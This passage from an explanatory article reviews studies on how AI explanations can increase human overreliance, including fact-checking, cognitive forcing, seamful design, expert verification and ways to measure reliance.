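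Explanations are also unusually easy to check in a maze. A path that goes through a wall is clearly wrong, but nothing in a list of the factors behind a credit score shows an error so plainly. The blue path is even less realistic, because drawing it required the exact location of the system's error, and a real system with that information could have corrected its answer.

Fact-checking is closer to ordinary use. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and two evidence documents they could open. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research. Those who saw the verdict and a certainty score but no explanation accepted wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time. The rate was 39.5% among those who read explanations of the verdict, and 32.1% among those who read explanations of why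 the model was certain or uncertain. These differences were not significant.

The explanations therefore did no detectable harm, but they didn't reduce overreliance either. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence, which participants reported using more than anything else. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Explanations did replace some of the checking. Of the people without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Checking less seems to have been harmless here, but it would be riskier if an explanation misreported its sources.

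*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a chatbot that backed its claims about data with citations to the underlying analysis. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In a second experiment, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when citations were provided. This pattern would be expected if the citations helped people check the claims, rather than making every claim seem more credible. But the experiments measured perceived accuracy, and people may still act on a claim they rate as doubtful.

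### Better ratings, same judgement?

Some other recent results look less encouraging once wrong advice is taken into account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a real benefit, with no measurable drop in how often they overruled bad advice. But the paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People may simply have become a little more willing to agree. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanation interfaces increased people's understanding and trust, and these increases partly explained a rise in overreliance.

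*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether a language model could make charts from XAI tools easier to follow. Its 128 participants saw seven charts, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, they rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in self-rated understanding.

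This is good news only if the understanding was real, and the experiment did not test that. Most people who read the nutrition app's empty explanations also felt they understood the app. The AI-written texts were also partly promotional, because the researchers had instructed the model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy and to finish with how the chart helps real users. For a tool that finds defects in circuit boards, the text said that such charts had raised inspectors' detection rate from 82% to 93%. A reader could reasonably trust the tool more after learning this, without understanding the chart any better.

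*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. Ratings of understanding and trust mostly track plausibility. The bail explanation was highly plausible but left the law students worse at judging the model.

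### Whether the reader can find the mistake

Most of the experiments that found harm gave people no practical way to discover what was wrong. Correll and colleagues left out the measures that would have exposed the model, and the people reading headlines had no sources. In the large mazes, by contrast, the explanation made the error easy to find. Whether people could find the error seems to matter more than whether the explanation was true, since the bar-exam experiment found harm even though the facts about the candidates were all true.

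It also explains some results that fit neither account well. The law students rejected the bail model when its explanation mentioned race, and invalid arguments for false headlines were less convincing. In both cases, people could see the flaw in the explanation itself. People seem to rely on an explanation's content when they can make sense of it, and on how impressive it looks when they can't. If so, the badge account is roughly right about unlabelled Q-values but doesn't apply to a highlighted path through a wall.

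In each case, though, the researchers decided whether the mistake would be visible. Their experiments show what happens under each condition, but not which condition is more common in real products. Many real explanations are probably more like the bar-exam screen than the maze, because systems tend to be most useful where their answers are hard to check. Explanations that cite documents or calculations may be an exception, if people look at them.

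## What designers and researchers should do about it

If explanations mislead people mainly when they can't find the mistake, designers could try to make mistakes easier to find or make people look harder, and researchers have proposed ways to do each. Other researchers want teams to search for pitfalls before release, and some would stop explaining black boxes to users.

### Showing the seams

Ehsan and Riedl doubt that anyone can eliminate pitfalls, so in *Explainability Pitfalls* they propose ways to become more resilient to them. They ask researchers to study a wider range of people in realistic settings. For example, a study of only AI students or only laypeople would have shown just one of the reasons the robot's numbers impressed people.

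They want organisations to run "pitfall literacy" programmes for designers and users. In one suggested exercise, a team imagines the worst news headline its product could cause.

They advise designers to encourage users to reflect on explanations rather than just accept them, mainly through seamful design. This means deliberately showing users some of a system's limits and the joins between its parts so that they stop and think. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of a map of WiFi coverage in a home. Someone who can see where the signal is weak won't expect it to work everywhere. In an AI system, a seam might be that the model learned from North American data while its users are in South Asia. Seamful design also hides distracting details.

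Ehsan and Riedl suggest combining this with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the outcome would change if the situation were different. They don't draw a seamful version of the robot's display, but it is easy to imagine one. In the earlier example, where the robot moves right, its screen might show this instead of four bare Q-values:

- Chosen move: right (estimated value 7.4). Next best: wait (3.0).
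- If the way right were blocked, the robot would wait.
- These values are estimates from practice runs. They do not show why a move is good.
- The robot has had little practice near lava, so its estimates there are less reliable.

The second line takes no extra work to produce, because it follows from the ranking. To answer a more interesting question, such as what the robot would do if a boulder were not there, the designers would have to run the model again on an altered scene. The last line is the most useful and the hardest to write, because the designers would have to know where the robot lacks practice.

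Ehsan and Riedl do not test these recommendations, and they leave the effect of training programmes to future work. Direct evidence on whether seamful explanations reduce overreliance is hard to find. *Explainable AI Reloaded* describes a co-design study in which 43 AI users identified benefits of the approach, but this does not show that it helps people make better decisions.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) gives some reason for caution. It tested a debugging exercise meant to teach people that an AI system's advice and explanations can be wrong. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the system's performance or help them rely on it more appropriately. People who saw the system's weaknesses early on underestimated it and used it less. A warning about lava could have the same effect on someone who has not yet seen the robot do anything well, though the experiment did not test seamful explanations.

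### Looking for pitfalls before release

Anik and Bunt object that teams usually look for pitfalls only after building and releasing an explanation. They suggest that researchers systematically review the known pitfalls and list the ones that tend to come with each goal of an explanation. A team that wants to increase trust, for example, would look for overreliance. Anik and Bunt also want designers to ask "what could go wrong if this explanation works too well?"

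Detailed explanations take more mental effort to read, so Anik and Bunt also tested versions that revealed the detail only on demand, a common way to keep a screen manageable. These versions did not reliably reduce the effort or meaningfully change trust or perceived understanding, although people felt they learned more. There may have been little effort to remove, since even the detailed explanations averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale of mental load. Shortening the text did not clearly solve the problem either, because the summaries sometimes left people uncertain.

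Anik and Bunt make several proposals:

- **Warning labels and non-goals.** A description of training data could carry a note that it helps people judge what the data cover, but cannot show that an individual prediction is correct or fair.
- **A visible next step.** The user could inspect part of the data, compare groups, report a concern or ask a person to take over.
- **Audits and reviews.** Teams would examine how explanations work under time pressure or when the stakes are high, and repeat the check periodically, as many already do for privacy.
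- **A pitfall registry.** Teams would record what they found so that later projects could learn from it.

Warning labels are also untested. People who skip parts of an explanation, as some participants did, may skip its warning label too. Offering people a next step seems more promising, at least if it leads them to the right information. In the bar-exam experiment, a button that compared predictions by race and gender would have immediately shown that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

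The registry could help with negligence, since a team can hardly call an effect unanticipated if its own company has already recorded it. Other companies would benefit only if the company published its registry, which it may not want to do if it is worried about lawsuits.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

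Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and estimated how much it would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar the flavour would be. A quarter of the time, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

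With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was uncertain. With the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
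|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The averages across all questions don't show this, but they do suggest that forcing lowered success when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that success on the rest was roughly 72% with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise the same concern, that forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice.

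Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mostly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

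They also warn that forcing may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Only people high in this trait got significantly better at giving the complete answer, which included both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. People high and low in the trait improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They did worst among people low in need for cognition.

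*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI assistants now often present before a long task. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of them with a planted error. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

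People who answered questions about assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these questions reduced it most. But the rate was significantly lower only than that of the "what if" group, not that of people who answered no questions. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but ranked last after a statistical model adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful. It would be hard to recommend either kind of question on this evidence.

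Designers can also leave out part of the explanation so that users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments, because anyone can check a path by following it, and hiding part of the path makes that harder.

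*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mainly evaluated such methods within single sessions. A 30-second wait is tolerable in a 15-minute study, but someone who makes a hundred decisions a day might spend it reading email.

A deeper objection to forcing is that it still centers on the machine's recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) instead proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the system helps people weigh the evidence for and against the options they are considering. *AI help me think but for myself* tested a similar idea on investment decisions. An AI that built on people's own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes than one that made recommendations, but the recommendations were easier to use and gave people more new ideas.

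### Verifying instead of explaining

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think repairs of this kind do not address the main problem. They object specifically to post hoc explanations of complex models when those explanations are meant to win or adjust end users' trust. They do not object to models simple enough to understand directly, or to developers using XAI tools for debugging.

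Afroogh and colleagues' most ambitious argument is a dilemma about XAI tools, which often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the second model matched the first completely and faithfully, the first would already be understandable and nobody would need the second. If it doesn't match, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

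An approximate explanation can be useful as long as people know roughly how good it is and where it fails, so the dilemma proves less than Afroogh and colleagues think. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can use it to find the station without a second map to explain the first. Afroogh and colleagues have a better argument when they note that the imitations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where the borderline cases are and people most need an explanation.

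In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the clinicians used a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is good evidence that the explanations failed as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that they caused the drop, since the biased advice could have done that by itself.

Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanation with verification. Doctors recommend acetaminophen (paracetamol) although scientists do not fully understand how it works, because clinical testing has shown that it does. In the same way, experts in each field would test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify those that pass and keep records of their accuracy. Ordinary users would rely on the experts, as patients rely on pharmacists. The proposal has three further parts:

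- research into when an AI system's output counts as scientific evidence
- professionals who adapt verified results for particular groups, such as children or patients
- XAI tools that developers use to study models, without presenting the results to users as reasons

They reject the suggestion that human-centered XAI could fix the field, comparing it to improving the walls of a house with bad foundations. They argue that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". But one of their examples, taken from Ehsan's own research, is a system that was 90% accurate but had only 10% user engagement because its developers overlooked social factors. Proponents of human-centered XAI would use this example to argue for their approach.

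The best reply to the complaint that explanations misdescribe the model is that it doesn't apply when people use an explanation to check the AI's answer. In the large mazes, the highlighted path only had to help people check whether the AI's exit was right. It didn't need to describe how the AI had chosen that exit.

Experts are also vulnerable to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Asking an expert to approve each answer as it appears would not avoid this problem, but certifying a system before release could avoid some of it, because testers could check the system against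 known outcomes.

Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert verification could introduce professional biases, slow down deployment and be captured by powerful interests. They also recommend cognitive forcing, which makes users ask why a recommendation might be wrong, so their practical advice is closer to the reformers' than their rhetoric suggests. Certification would not do much for a rejected loan applicant. Even if experts have approved the bank's model, she still needs to know whether she has grounds to contest the decision.

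### How to detect a pitfall

Any of these remedies could fail without users noticing, so teams need tests that do not depend on users' opinions. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) show how far users' opinions can differ from their performance. They taught online participants two chess tactics: the fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

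When participants made a mistake during practice, a computer agent recommended the best move. One group received only the move. A second also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). A player who solved a puzzle in two moves, the minimum, would score 0.129 by finishing in 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48. Test scores averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after placebic ones. Only the difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant. Satisfaction and ratings of how well the agent explained its moves did not differ significantly between the groups, so researchers who only surveyed the players would have missed the difference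 in learning.

The researchers expected placebic explanations to please people more than no explanation, but found no such effect. They also excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people left them unfinished, took too long or made too many mistakes. These exclusions may have removed more weak players from some groups than from others.

Still, the study shows why an evaluation needs to compare an explanation with both a placebo and no explanation. If the explanation does better than no explanation but not better than the placebo, the benefit probably comes from being given any reason at all. If it does better than only the placebo, the placebo may have done harm, which is possible here because the placebic group had the lowest average in the test.

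The chess agent always recommended the right move, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. To measure it, researchers have to include wrong advice and record how often people follow it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and found that neither written nor visual explanations significantly increased the difference. Tests should also include easy and hard cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that studies often ignore difficulty, and in the maze experiments the benefit appeared only in the largest mazes.

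An invented example shows what overall accuracy can hide. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. A decision is correct when the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
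| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 56 + 12 = 68 | 64 + 8 = 72 |

Accuracy has risen by four points, but overreliance has risen from 40% to 60%. A team that measured only accuracy would release the explanation. People now follow right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, and the gap between the two has shrunk from 30 points to 20. They accept more advice overall and are slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would score 80%, higher than either group.

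The improvement also depends on how accurate the AI is. The explanation leads to 10 more correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and 20 fewer for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so it raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI were right only 60% of the time in a harder setting, and people behaved the same way, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 66% to 64%.
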